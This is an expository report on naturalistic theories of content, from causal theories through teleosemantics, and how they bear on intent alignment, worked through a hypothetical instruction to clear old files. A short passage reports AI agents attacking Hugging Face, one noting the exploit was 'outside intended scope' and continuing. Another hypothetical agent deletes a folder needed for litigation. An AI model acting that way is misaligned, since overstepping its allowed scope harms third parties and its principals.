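# Naturalistic theories of content and what an AI's principals mean

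## Intent alignment and the question of what fixes a person's meaning

An AI system is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its principals want or mean it to do. A principal is a person or organisation on whose behalf an AI acts and whose instructions it follows. Naturalistic theories of content, which come from the philosophy of mind and language, try to explain how thoughts and words can be about anything, and what they mean, using only descriptive facts, such as facts about causes, natural selection, learning, intentions and conventions. These theories bear on intent alignment because an AI can try to do what its principal means only if the principal means something, and a theory of content tries to explain what makes that so.

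### Trying to do what someone wants

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called an AI, A, aligned with its operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". On the podcast AXRP (2021), he gave this property the more specific name of intent alignment. It concerns the AI's motives, not its knowledge or skill. Christiano's model is a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to help H. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction, miss a side effect, or not know that H would mind the side effect, and still be aligned with H. Knowing everything about H would make the assistant better but not, on this definition, more aligned.

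In one of Christiano's examples, A believes that H likes apples and goes out to buy some, but H prefers oranges. Christiano counts A as aligned because he reads "what H wants" de dicto, so A only has to be trying to do whatever H wants, under that description. On a de re reading, A would have to be trying to bring about the particular thing H in fact wants, which is oranges, so A fails. He thinks the de re reading is defensible but likes it less, because it brings in many subproblems that seem to him less urgent and likely to need quite different techniques. Both readings require H to have a preference for oranges, since otherwise A would have nothing to be mistaken about.

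Christiano acknowledges this gap. He finds it unclear how to apply "trying" to a machine, since one cannot simply read an AI's motives off the objective its developers optimised it for, and he considers "what H wants" even more problematic. He counts working out what that expression means as part of the alignment problem, and says that without more clarity about it nobody will be able to build an AI that tries to do what H wants. So he treats the question of what makes an AI's view of H's wants correct as part of alignment, even though he excludes mistakes about what a particular H wants.

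*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) separates three ideals called alignment: AI that reliably does the tasks people give it, AI that does not worsen undesirable social trends, and AI that does not optimise for undesirable effects in the world, up to and including taking control. Only the first takes people's intentions as its standard. Christiano's notion does not fit neatly under any one of them, since its target is what people want, but the failure he described on AXRP was an AI working at cross purposes to humanity. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), scientists still know so little about what coherent goals, if any, today's AI systems have that much safety research settles for "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". Applying that standard does not require knowing what the AI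 is trying to do, but it still requires knowing what people intend.

### Dana's instruction

Suppose Dana tells an AI agent with access to her office's files, "Clear the old files off the shared drive." Lawyers now need one of the old folders for a court case, but Dana has forgotten about it, so she has no thought either way about deleting it when she gives the instruction.

At least three contents fit what she said. She may have meant every file past a certain age, which would include the folder. She may have meant only the old files that nobody needs any more, which would not include it. Or she may have meant the old files she would agree to delete if someone went through the list with her. In that case, the answer depends on what she would say about a folder she does not remember, and on how much the other person would tell her about it.

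Suppose two agents both delete the folder. The first doesn't know about the court case. The second has read the lawyers' emails and deletes the folder anyway because it is old. If Dana meant the files that nobody needs, the first agent was aligned but made a mistake, and the second was either misaligned or badly wrong about what she wanted. If she meant every file past a certain age, both agents did what she wanted, and an agent that kept the folder would have departed from her instruction. No amount of information about the agents can settle which verdicts are correct, because that depends on what Dana meant, and so on whatever fixes her meaning.

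An obvious reply is that the agent should ask her. Christiano agrees up to a point, but he thinks an aligned AI would weigh how much the decision matters to H, how confident it is in its current guess and how annoying the question would be. AI developers give similar guidance. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, tells Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. For example, a user who wants "a word that means happy" may well want several, and a user who wants an essay to flow better probably does not want its content rewritten. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also discusses underspecified instructions, especially those given to agents that have to fill in details on their own while controlling their effects on the real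 world.

This is sensible advice, and an agent that followed it and knew about the court case would probably save the folder. But it leaves open what the agent is estimating. To decide that the folder is worth asking about, the agent already needs some view of what Dana meant. And once Dana hears about the court case, her answer is a new decision based on new information. It settles what the agent should do next, but it is harder to tell whether it also reflects what she meant this morning.

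The difference matters most when something has gone wrong. Suppose the agent deletes the folder and Dana protests that she never meant *that* one. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that unless the intention is independent of the outcome, people can describe almost any harmful result afterwards as "unintended", and misalignment becomes a catch-all explanation for failure instead of something testable. Großmann compares this with negligence law, which judges an action by what was knowable at the time, and proposes judging alignment the same way, against targets fixed in advance.

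Großmann recounts that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, one of them wrote that the exploit was "outside intended scope" and then continued. We don't need philosophy to see that the developers did not intend the attack. Dana's case is harder because she never considered the folder, so there is no past decision about it to find.

### Content, satisfaction conditions and misrepresentation

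The *content* of a mental state or sentence is what it is about. The belief that it is raining is about rain, and a desire for chocolate is directed at chocolate. Philosophers call this aboutness "intentionality", a term that Franz Brentano reintroduced in 1874. Intentionality is easy to confuse with intending, but beliefs, memories and desires all have it, just as an intention to clear a drive does.

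People can assess mental states because those states have content. They judge beliefs true or false, memories accurate or inaccurate, desires satisfied or unsatisfied, and the brain's instructions to the muscles well or badly executed. Each verdict depends on both the state's content and how the world is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of the belief that today is sunny. Whether that belief is true depends on its content as well as the weather, since the same weather might make the belief that today is hot false. A belief's *truth condition* is the state of the world that would make it true. Desires, intentions and instructions have *satisfaction conditions*, the states of the world that would fulfil them. The satisfaction condition of Dana's intention is that certain files are gone from the shared drive and the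 rest are still there, and the difficulty is to say which files.

*Misrepresentation* occurs when a state represents the world as being a way it is not, as when someone believes on a cloudy day that it is sunny. Philosophers often treat the capacity to misrepresent as essential to representation. A state can be the belief that today is sunny only if it is true on sunny days and false on others. When smoke means fire in what philosophers call the natural sense of "means", the smoke's presence guarantees the fire. If there turns out to be no fire, the smoke was not mistaken, because it did not mean fire. An agent's belief that Dana wants the folder gone can be mistaken. Her desire can go unsatisfied but cannot be false in that way, and she can express it badly, for instance by saying "the shared drive" when she means her own drive.

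A theory of content has to answer two easily confused questions. The representational-status question is what makes a state a representation at all, and the content-determination question is why it has the particular content it has. Few people doubt that Dana has desires and intentions, so the "wants" half of Christiano's definition almost entirely concerns content-determination. If her intention is about files that nobody needs, why is it about those and not about files past a certain age? The representational-status question matters more for the "trying" half, because it is open to doubt whether an AI has aims in the relevant sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that the philosophical debate has also tended to concentrate on content-determination.

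Words seem to get their content from people. A percent sign, or a red octagon at a road junction, means what it does because of a social arrangement. Thoughts seem to be different. People could think about percentages before anyone had agreed on a sign for them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* notes, and causal theorists therefore take the content of thoughts to be underived. Dana's sentence may owe its meaning partly to her intention and partly to the conventions of English, but that leaves the content of her intention unexplained.

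### Naturalism and two kinds of norm

A theory of content is *naturalistic* if it explains what gives a state its content using only facts that do not already involve meaning. People seek such theories because they draw from the natural sciences a picture of the world in which neither aboutness nor consciousness is a basic ingredient. The constraint rules out some tempting answers. For example, a computer's trackpad has the function of moving the cursor because its designers intended it to. Using functions of that kind to explain what the designers' own intentions are about would be circular, because the functions depend on those intentions.

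Proponents of teleological theories, which derive content from biological functions, usually aim to describe the real nature of beliefs and desires, much as chemists describe the real nature of water. Most people can recognise water without knowing its chemistry, and Dana's colleagues can often tell what she wants without a theory of what wanting is. So a theory of content could be correct without giving an AI any way to find out what a given person means. Intent alignment needs both a fact about what the person means, which the AI can get right or wrong, and a way for the AI to discover that fact. Theories of content primarily address the first need.

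To call a belief mistaken or a desire unsatisfied is to apply a standard, and standards seem hard to fit into a purely factual account. David Hume warned against deriving claims about what ought to be from claims about what is. The usual reply separates two kinds of norm. A *descriptive norm* is a standard that something can meet or miss, but it entails nothing about what anyone ought to do. For example, the pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin. Joe's damaged gland secretes none, so it falls short of that standard, but it does not follow that anyone ought to repair it. A *prescriptive norm*, such as "nobody ought to destroy evidence", does entail what someone ought to do. On this distinction, as the Stanford Encyclopedia sets it out, a statement is prescriptive only if an ought-claim follows from it without any further premise.

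In Dana's case, what she meant is easy to distinguish from what the agent ought to do. On the naturalist's view, "Dana meant the folder to go" is a descriptive claim, true or false like any other. A theory of content covers only what she meant, so concluding that the agent ought to delete the folder requires a further premise, perhaps that agents ought to do whatever their principals mean them to do. With a court case pending, that premise looks doubtful.

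Teleological theorists hold that the norms of content are descriptive rather than prescriptive, because they derive them from the norms of function. Some critics reply that talk of biological function is itself covertly prescriptive. Others debate whether meaning itself is normative. The "simple argument" concludes that it is, because a meaningful expression necessarily has conditions under which it applies correctly. Philosophers still dispute whether this conclusion follows, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* reports little consensus on whether meaning or content is normative.

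### Five tests for a purely factual target

A purely factual target for intent alignment would specify, in wholly descriptive terms, what a principal wants or means. Such a target is appealing because people with different moral views could agree on whether an AI had hit it, just as they can agree on whether a gland secretes melatonin. This report applies the same five tests to each of the theories of content that follow.

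1. *Error.* The theory must leave room for an agent to be wrong about what Dana means, and for Dana to express her own meaning badly. If she meant whatever the agent ended up doing, no agent could ever get her wrong.
2. *Determinacy.* The content must be definite enough to act on. It need not settle the fate of every file, but it has to separate "past a certain age" from "no longer needed", since these call for different actions.
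3. *New desires and intentions.* Dana formed her intention this morning, and it concerns shared drives, which her distant ancestors never met. A theory that works only for hunger and thirst, or for a frog's perception of its prey, does not reach her.
4. *Cases never considered.* The theory must have something to say about the forgotten folder. That may be that her intention covers it or that it does not. It may even be that there is no fact of the matter, though an agent then has to get its guidance from somewhere else.
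5. *No unreduced normative term.* A theorist may use words such as "function" or "correct", provided that descriptive facts then explain them. Stopping at what Dana ought to have meant, or at the reasonable reading of her words, is not allowed. Practical guidance often does stop there: Askell and colleagues warn Claude against assumptions about what a user "really" wants that go "beyond what is reasonable". That is no flaw in guidance, but it is not a purely factual target.

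A theory can fail some of these tests and still be a good account of what frogs see, because the requirements that it handle new desires and unforeseen cases come from alignment, not from the philosophy of perception. The tests are also in tension with one another. The easiest way to extend Dana's intention to the folder is to ask what a sensible person in her position would have said about it, but a theory that leaves a word like "sensible" unexplained fails the fifth test.

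## Causal and informational theories of content

Causal theories of content start from the idea that thoughts about cats are about cats because cats cause them. They explain content in terms of causes, laws of nature and probabilities. They don't appeal to what a mental state is *supposed* to do, so even descriptive norms have no place in their foundations. If such a theory worked, what Dana meant by her instruction would be the same sort of fact as the temperature in her office.

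In *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor (1984) held that a naturalistic theory of content must complete the sentence "R represents S if and only if C" with a condition C that contains no word for meaning or aboutness. He knew of only two candidates that anyone had proposed for C, resemblance and causation, and he thought resemblance was certainly wrong. Mao resembles his portrait as much as it resembles him, but he does not represent it. Resemblance also cannot pick out an individual. A photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin Trudy, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is apparently a photograph of Judy because she had the right causal part in producing it. Causation also has the best claim to be natural, since, as Fodor remarked, to wonder whether it belongs to the natural order is to wonder whether there is a natural order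 at all.

### The disjunction problem

On the *crude causal theory*, a type of mental state represents that an F is present if and only if the state is always caused by the presence of an F. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Joan, who sometimes mistakes a small fox for a cat. Suppose that cats cause 95% of the occurrences of the state she expresses by saying "There's a cat", and small foxes in bad light cause the other 5%. The state cannot mean *cat*, because it is not always caused by a cat. It means *cat or small fox*, because one or the other always causes it. When Joan looks at a fox and says "There's a cat", her thought is therefore true. Any new mistake would widen the content in the same way, so she could never be wrong. Fodor named this the *disjunction problem*, because the theory assigns an "or" content where there should be a simple one.

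Relaxing the theory does not help much. Suppose Fs had to cause only 90% of the occurrences. *Cat* would pass with 95%, but *cat or small fox* would still pass with 100%, and so would *animal*. Choosing the narrowest content that passes would make the content too narrow. If tailless cats cause 1% of the occurrences, *cat with a tail* passes with 94%, and Joan would be making a mistake whenever she took a tailless cat for a cat.

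Robert Rupert's "best test" theory of 1999 instead measures how often each kind of thing triggers the state when the person meets one. If Joan has met 100 cats, of which 95 triggered the state, and 200 foxes, of which 5 did, cats score 95% and foxes 2.5%, so the state means *cat*. Rupert considers only natural kinds, such as species and minerals, which rules out *cat or small fox*. This is an improvement, and it uses only a record of encounters, but it still gives odd results. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that if a child thinks of pigs more reliably on hearing "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" than on meeting a pig, the theory might imply that the child is thinking about the question. The restriction to natural kinds also prevents the theory from covering Dana's instruction, since old files are not a natural kind.

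The same problem would affect an AI agent. If the agent's state "Dana wants this gone" meant whatever caused it, anything that led the agent to delete a folder would be part of what the state meant, and the agent could not misunderstand Dana.

### Dretske: information and the learning period

Fred Dretske, who like Dennis Stampe was one of the Wisconsin philosophers of Fodor's title, tried to build content out of information. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, summarised the theory of his 1981 book. A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is F when

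P(*s* is F | *r*, *k*) = 1, while P(*s* is F | *k*) < 1,

where *k* is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if, given the reading, it is certain that there is some. Information in this sense is objective. Tree rings carried it before anyone existed to read them.

Dretske had three reasons for requiring a probability of exactly one. First, if 0.9 were enough, a signal that made it 0.91 likely that an animal is a cat and 0.91 likely that it is hungry would carry both pieces of information. But if the two are independent, the probability that it is a hungry cat is only about 0.83, so the signal would not carry that information. Second, information could be lost in copying. If each step in a chain of messages is 0.91 reliable, two steps together can fall below 0.9, even though each step meets the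 threshold. Third, someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red, and it is hard to see why any other threshold below one would be enough for knowledge.

The drawback is that information cannot be false. If the probability of a cat given the signal is one, there is a cat. Joan's state does not carry the information that a cat is present. At best, it carries the information that a cat or a small fox is present, which is the content the crude theory gave it.

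Requiring error-free signals may also be too strict. *Probability and information* (1983), a commentary on Dretske's summary, objects that some errors persist despite all efforts to eliminate them, and that any proper theory of observation has to allow for this. Dretske dealt with such worries through channel conditions. A voltmeter's spring could weaken or its wires could corrode, but people who use the meter treat these conditions as fixed when they work out the probabilities. He admitted that there is "a certain arbitrary or pragmatic element" in what counts as fixed. That may be harmless in a theory of knowledge, but it is awkward for a purely factual target, because somebody's purposes seem to decide which possibilities to ignore. The variable *k*, which stands for what a receiver knows, has a related defect, because that knowledge is itself a state with content. Dretske's later definition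 therefore leaves *k* out.

Dretske still needed an account of false belief, and he found it in learning. A blue patch on a map means water because mapmakers gave blue that job, and it still means water when they print it in the wrong place. Nobody assigns jobs to brain states, but he thought that brain states acquire jobs during learning. A child sees birds and things that are not birds, gets feedback, and develops an internal state that responds to the information that something is a bird. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the aeroplane has triggered a state that developed to carry information about birds, and the child has a false belief.

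Fodor called this "ingenious but hopeless", partly because there is no moment at which a child stops learning a word and starts using it in earnest. His main objection holds even if there is such a moment. If the aeroplane had flown past on the last day of training instead of the day after, it would presumably have triggered the same state, since it did so a day later. So the training linked the state with birds or aeroplanes, not with birds alone, and the child's thought is true.

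One could reply that the teacher would have corrected the child. Fodor accepted that correction would separate birds from aeroplanes, but he thought it would do so through the teacher's intention to reward the word only for birds. A theory that explains the content of the pupil's thoughts by the content of the teacher's has not explained content. The objection is weaker when the feedback comes from the world rather than from a teacher. Dretske's later theories, on which a state represents what it has the function of indicating, develop this possibility.

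### Stampe: normal conditions

Stampe, whose 1977 paper did much to start the modern debate, suggested that only causes operating under normal conditions fix content. A tree usually adds one ring a year, so under normal conditions the number of rings represents its age. After a drought, the stump may have one ring too few and so misrepresent the age. On this view, Joan's cat-state means *cat* because only cats cause it in good light and at a reasonable distance, and when a fox causes it at dusk, she misrepresents the fox as a cat.

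It is difficult to say which conditions are normal without assuming what the state means. The height of a thermometer's column varies with the air temperature as long as there is a vacuum in the tube. We treat the temperature as what the column measures and the vacuum as a background condition because people make thermometers to measure temperature. Fodor compared this with a coin in his pocket, whose diameter varies with both his body heat and the air temperature. When either is constant, the diameter tracks the other, so there are no grounds for saying that the coin represents the air temperature and that a constant body temperature is merely a normal condition.

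Fodor found a further gap even where everyone agrees about what is normal. Suppose rings represent a tree's age when conditions are normal, and beetles have bored something like an extra ring into the stump. It follows only that the marks *would* have represented the age if conditions had been normal, not that they misrepresent it now. To reach that conclusion, one must add that the abnormal marks and the normal ones are supposed to do the same job. Fodor concluded that the argument depends entirely on "supposed to", the notion that causal theories were meant to do without.

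### Fodor: asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution, which he published in 1987 and revised in 1990, drops the search for special situations and compares the causal laws themselves. Foxes cause Joan's cat-state, he observed, only because cats do. If cats stopped triggering it, foxes would stop too, since a fox gets through only by looking like a cat. If foxes stopped triggering it, perhaps because Joan bought better glasses, cats would carry on as before. A mental symbol "X", such as a type of brain event, therefore means X if:

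1. it is a law that Xs cause "X"s;
2. when anything else, Y, causes "X"s, it does so only because Xs do, and not the other way round;
3. this dependence holds at the time in question and is not just a remnant of how the person learned the symbol.

The third condition is meant to handle cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes the dog salivate only because food once did, but salivation does not mean food.

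Lancaster University's *Fodor*, a set of course notes, explains the dependence by comparing naming with paging. People can page someone by name only because they use the name for that person, but they could use the name without ever paging anyone. On this theory, Joan's state would still mean *cat* even if she lived among foxes and was wrong more often than right, as long as the foxes' power to trigger it depended on the cats' power and not the reverse. Questions such as "What kind of animal says miaow?" also bring cats to mind without becoming part of the state's content.

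Some cases are a problem for Fodor's conditions. An electrode could presumably trigger any brain event independently of cats, and a single such cause violates the second condition. People once could not tell jadeite from nephrite and called both jade. One law links jadeite to the concept and another links nephrite to it, but neither law depends more on the other, so the theory cannot assign either mineral as the content. Jesse Prinz's later theory combines Fodor's approach with Dretske's. As Artiga (2012) describes it, Xs must cause the concept in all nearby possible worlds in which the person has it. Prinz also counts what originally caused the concept, which would favour jadeite if the person had first learned the word from a piece of jadeite.

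A more general objection is that the dependence has no obvious reason to run only one way. Joan's cat-state is physically some pattern of neurochemical activity, and foxes seem as capable of causing it as cats are, so it is hard to see why they could do so *only because* cats can. The natural explanation is that the state means *cat* and Joan mistakes the fox for one. But that explanation relies on the state's meaning, which Fodor needed the dependence to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats this as one instance of a recurring problem, in which attempts to separate the causes that fix content from the rest risk relying on meaning.

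Fodor's defender can reply that a theory of content only has to state the condition, and that why a brain satisfies it is a question for psychology. That seems fair, but there must still be some way to establish, without appeal to meaning, that the condition holds in a real brain. *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* presses this point against Fodor, arguing that the laws governing actual thinkers must show the dependence and that it is not enough to consider hypothetical thinkers who satisfy his conditions.

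Opinion on the whole programme remains divided. *Naturalizing Content* concludes that a naturalistic theory of meaning in terms of information is unlikely to be found. According to the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, three philosophers with ties to Rutgers University said it was accepted wisdom there that nobody had properly solved the disjunction problem. The post itself is more optimistic.

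### Desire

The examples so far are all beliefs or perceptions, which are normally caused by the things they are about. Desires usually have other causes. People seldom want chocolate because chocolate is present, and Dana's intention to have old files gone cannot result from their being gone, because they are still there. Its cause may have been a warning that the drive was nearly full. If a state is about whatever causes it, then her intention was about the warning.

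Causal theories face a problem even if they can pick out the right cause. Fodor noted that whatever causes a belief must have happened, so a theory that identifies a belief's truth condition with its cause makes every belief true. Likewise, if a desire's satisfaction condition were its cause, every desire would already be satisfied when it arose. This is a problem for any *tracking theory*, meaning any theory that explains content by how a state responds to conditions in the world.

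Fodor's framework offers an explanation of how a desire can be about something that didn't cause it. In *Fodor's Asymmetric Dependency Theory*, Uslu divides Fodor's account of the mind into one part about attitudes, such as believing and wanting, and another about content. On Fodor's account, thoughts are made of mental symbols, rather as sentences are made of words, and each symbol gets its content from causes. A whole thought is a belief or a desire because of the role it plays in the mind. Dana's symbol for files gets its content from occasions when she encounters files. She can use the same symbol in the belief that there are files on the drive and in the desire that there should be none. The belief tends to result from perception and feed into reasoning. The desire, together with her beliefs about how to get rid of files, leads her to act or to instruct an agent. The desire is about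 files because it contains that symbol, so no file had to cause the desire itself.

This is a good answer to a large part of the problem. It explains how Dana can want something that has never existed, such as an empty shared drive, just as people can think about unicorns by combining the ideas of a horse and a horn. It needs supplementing for "no longer needed", which includes negation. Negation does not cause anything, so causal theorists usually explain it by its role in reasoning. The answer also depends entirely on the content of the individual concepts, since a desire is only as definite as the symbols in it.

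### Dana's concept of an old file

Suppose Dana has looked at a file and thought of it as old 100 times. In 94 cases the file was more than five years old and nobody needed it, in 4 it was more than five years old but somebody still needed it, and in 2 it was recent but no longer needed. *More than five years old* fits 98 of the cases, *no longer needed* fits 96, and *more than five years old or no longer needed* fits all 100. On the crude theory, the last of these is therefore what she means by an old file, and she cannot have misjudged any of the 100. The forgotten folder would be removed because of its age, and a useless draft from last week would be removed too.

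Dretske considered a similar case. Everything that teaches a child the concept of water also contains oxygen, yet the child does not learn the concept of oxygen. Dretske proposed testing the child with rust or air, which contain oxygen but are not water. The child does not respond to them, so oxygen was not what the child had become sensitive to. The same test should work on Dana. One could show her a file that is old but needed and another that is recent but useless, and see which she calls old.

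The forgotten folder is a file of the first sort. If someone told her about the court case, she might say, "That isn't an old file, we're using it." Her use of the concept would then depend on whether anyone needs the file, with age as a clue, and Fodor's conditions would favour *no longer needed* as its content. Or she might say, "It's old, but keep it," in which case her concept would be about age. If the concept also determines what she intended, she intended the folder to go and would now be changing her mind.

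This result is more definite than one might expect from a theory built on causes, and it does not depend on guessing at Dana's hidden motives. But it has two weaknesses. First, the test requires somebody to tell her that the lawyers need the folder, so her reaction depends on a belief that already has content. This is not necessarily circular, since a causal theorist could fix the content of *need* separately, but it does mean that Dana's concept cannot be settled on its own. Second, the natural explanation of why age matters to her only as a clue to need is that she *means* files nobody needs, which brings back the objection to asymmetric dependence.

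The other weakness concerns the content of Dana's intention. If she would say "It's old, but keep it", most people would hesitate to conclude that she meant the folder to go. They would assume she intended an unspoken exception for files in use. On Fodor's view, her intention includes an exception only if some symbol in it stands for that exception, and Dana had not thought about lawyers or files in use. A defender of the theory must either find such a symbol or conclude that she would be adding the exception later.

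### Scores on the five tests

| Theory | Error | Determinacy | New desires and intentions | Cases never considered | No unreduced normative term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude causal theory | Fails | Fails: gives "or" contents | Only with Fodor's account of desire | Silent until the case arises | Passes |
| Dretske, 1981 | Fails if Fodor is right about the learning period | Partial: separates properties that can be tested apart | Only with Fodor's account of desire | Partial: what would trigger the concept | Doubtful: channel conditions, the teacher |
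| Stampe's normal conditions | Passes once "normal" has a definition | Partial | Only with Fodor's account of desire | Partial | Doubtful: "normal" |
| Fodor's asymmetric dependence | Passes | Passes where the dependence holds | Passes for concepts with causes | Partial: unspoken exceptions drop out | Disputed |

Causal and informational theories do best on new desires, even though desire looked like their worst case. If symbols can recombine, Dana can have desires about shared drives without anything in her ancestry having prepared her for them. But this depends on her concepts having suitable causes, and *something I would agree to delete* is a less promising candidate than *file*.

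Fodor's theory gets a partial mark on unconsidered cases. It does better than theories that rely on a person's actual history because laws cover things that have not happened yet. It can be true now that the forgotten folder would trigger Dana's concept if she came across it. But the laws do not settle how much she should know when she finds it, and her answer may depend on that.

The first and last columns are also in tension. The crude theory uses no normative terms, but it leaves no room for error. Stampe made room for error by adding *normal*, and Dretske by adding a period of teaching, but in each case Fodor found an appeal to what something was supposed to do. His own theory avoids such words, but only if the dependence it relies on can be explained without mentioning meaning. In 1984, before he proposed that theory, he thought a naturalist could accept "supposed to", provided it came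 from nature and not from anyone's intentions.

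## Teleosemantics, or content from natural selection

Natural selection may explain how something can be "supposed to" do what nobody intended it to do, as hearts are supposed to pump blood. *Teleosemantics* is the family of theories that derive content from functions like the heart's. On these theories, a perception, belief or desire also has a function, which determines what it is about. The theories disagree about which function matters, so they can give different contents to the same state.

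### How a part can have a function and fail at it

Most of these theories use a *selected-effect* account, on which a part's function is the effect that led natural selection to favour parts of its kind. Karen Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, defended a version for physiology. On her definition, an item X in an organism has the function of doing Z if:

1. items of X's type did Z in the organism's ancestors, and this contributed to the ancestors' inclusive fitness (roughly, their success in passing on their genes, including through relatives); and
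2. doing Z thereby caused natural selection to favour the genotype that X expresses.

Hearts pump blood and make a noise. Pumping helped our ancestors out-reproduce rivals with worse hearts, and the noise did not, so pumping is the heart's function and the noise is a side effect. An effect can also be useful without being a function. As *Learning and Selection* (2008) points out, a Bible in a soldier's breast pocket may stop a bullet, but that is not what the Bible is for.

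Functions of this kind also help explain why a part exists. Garson, in *Functions and Populations*, gives the example of zebra stripes, which biologists think deter biting flies. When they call this the function of the stripes, they often mean to explain why zebras have them. Today's zebras have stripes because earlier zebras had stripes that deterred flies, and those zebras did well. The explanation is therefore not paradoxical, even though deterring flies is an effect of having stripes.

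Neander's definition does not depend on what a particular heart can do, so a heart too deformed to pump still has the function of pumping. Most sperm never fertilise an egg, but fertilising an egg is still their function. Ruth Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) argues that accounts of function that ignore history deal badly with items that cannot do their jobs. If a part's function were just whatever it is currently disposed to do, a heart that couldn't pump would not have the function of pumping, and its failure to pump would not count as a malfunction.

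The crude causal theory of content had the same defect, since it implied that Joan could never mistake a fox for a cat. If her cat-state instead has the function of occurring when cats are present, it still has that function when a fox triggers it at dusk, so it misrepresents the fox as a cat. Whether "malfunction" is a normative notion is a separate dispute, but Neander's definition uses only ancestors, genes and causes.

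Two refinements matter for later theories. First, some theorists count only recent selection when they assign functions, because penguins' flippers evolved from forelimbs that helped birds to fly, but flight is no longer their function. Second, *Learning and Selection* holds that selection produces functions only where successful items leave copies of themselves. Waves on a beach grind soft rocks to sand and leave the hard ones, but on this view the rocks' hardness is not *for* surviving the waves, because rocks have no offspring that could inherit it.

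### Dretske: the function of indicating

In 1986, Dretske added functions to his earlier notion of information, which he now called *indicating*. Indication, like information, can never be false, but something can fail to indicate what it has the function of indicating, as a jammed fuel gauge does. Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating.

He tested the idea on bacteria that contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes. Scientific American's *Magnetic Navigation in Bacteria* (1981) explains that such bacteria swim towards the mud by following the inclined lines of the earth's magnetic field. Oxygen harms the bacteria in Dretske's example, so they are better off in the mud, which contains little of it. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. This looks like a mistake that occurs in nature and doesn't depend on human interpretation.

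Dretske saw that this might not be an error. If the function of the magnetosomes is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, the bar magnet produces an error, but if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they did so correctly. Selection does not seem to decide between these descriptions, since ancestral bacteria found the sediment *by* following the field.

This is now known as the *problem of distal content*, "distal" meaning further away along the chain of causes. When you see a chair across the room, your perception is about the chair, not the light it reflects or the pattern on your retina, although these also cause the perception. Adding a second sense doesn't solve the problem. If the bacteria could also find the sediment by detecting darkness, their inner state could still have the function of indicating "magnetic north or reduced light", and the disjunction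 problem would return.

Dretske's solution was to require learning. A creature that can keep learning new ways to detect the same distant thing has no fixed list of nearer causes that its state could be about, so the state must be about the distant thing itself. Critics dispute whether this works. Requiring learning also seems to rule out error in innate perceptual systems, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske appears to have dropped it as a general requirement in 1988.

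The same problem arises for an AI agent's beliefs about Dana. She types a message because she wants something, and the message causes a state in the agent. If the agent's developers trained it only on cases in which people typed what they wanted, the state's function could be to track either the wish or the text. The two differ when Dana asks the agent to clear "the shared drive" but means her own. If the function is to track the text, an agent that clears the shared drive has made no mistake about what its state represents.

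### Millikan: producers and consumers

Millikan's 1984 theory starts from how creatures use representations. Every representation, she argues, stands between a *producer*, which makes it, and one or more *consumers*, which respond to it. Natural selection or learning must have shaped the producer and consumers to cooperate.

A beaver that notices danger smacks the water with its tail, and nearby beavers dive for cover. The first beaver is the producer of the signal and the others are its consumers. To find out what the splash means, a theorist first asks what the consumers' response is for, which is to get them out of danger. The theorist then looks at the past occasions when diving helped beavers enough to explain why they still dive, and asks what the splashes corresponded to on those occasions that helps explain the success. They corresponded to danger nearby at that time, so that is what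 the splash means.

A splash can mean danger even if most splashes are false alarms. David Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, makes the point with vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Suppose that clouds and aeroplanes set off most of the eagle calls. Looking up at a cloud wastes a moment, but ignoring an eagle can be fatal, so a jumpy caller may do better than a careful one. The call still stayed in use only because of its benefits when there was an eagle. Millikan, unlike Dretske, therefore does not need a signal to guarantee its content.

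Millikan calls the conditions under which consumers succeeded in the past *Normal*, capitalized to mark the technical sense. Normal conditions need not be common, and one can identify them without knowing what a signal means. Millikan bases this definition on the history of selection, and Stampe's theory lacked a definition of this kind.

On Millikan's view, representations also belong to systems. A honey bee that has found nectar performs a waggle dance, and the other bees fly off in a direction and for a distance that depend on the dance. The direction and length of the waggle run vary with the nectar's location. The content of a dance comes from this *mapping rule*, so a dance with an unusual combination of direction and length still has a definite content. Similarly, replacing "Fred" with "Ginger" in a sentence makes a corresponding change in the state of affairs it represents.

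### Neander: response functions

Neander emphasized the producer instead. In her later work, she argued that perceptual systems have *response functions*. A system responds to something when that thing causes it to do something. The visual system, for instance, has the function of responding to red by going into a certain state, which she writes as RED. RED represents red because the system is supposed to produce RED in response to red.

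This idea alone would not solve the problem of distal content. A red apple affects the visual system only through the light it reflects, so selection must also have favoured responding to the light. Neander therefore gave the definition two clauses. A sensory-perceptual representation R in a system S has the content *C is present*, and not that some nearer cause of R is present, if:

1. selection favoured S for producing Rs in response to Cs; and
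2. if selection also favoured S for producing Rs in response to the nearer cause, it did so because this was a means of producing Rs in response to Cs, and not the other way round.

Responding to the light was a means of responding to the apple's colour, but not the reverse, so the perception is about the colour. Fodor's asymmetric dependence also used a one-way relation to choose among causes, but his relation held between present causal laws. Neander's holds between things that selection favoured in the past, and we can see what makes it run only one way.

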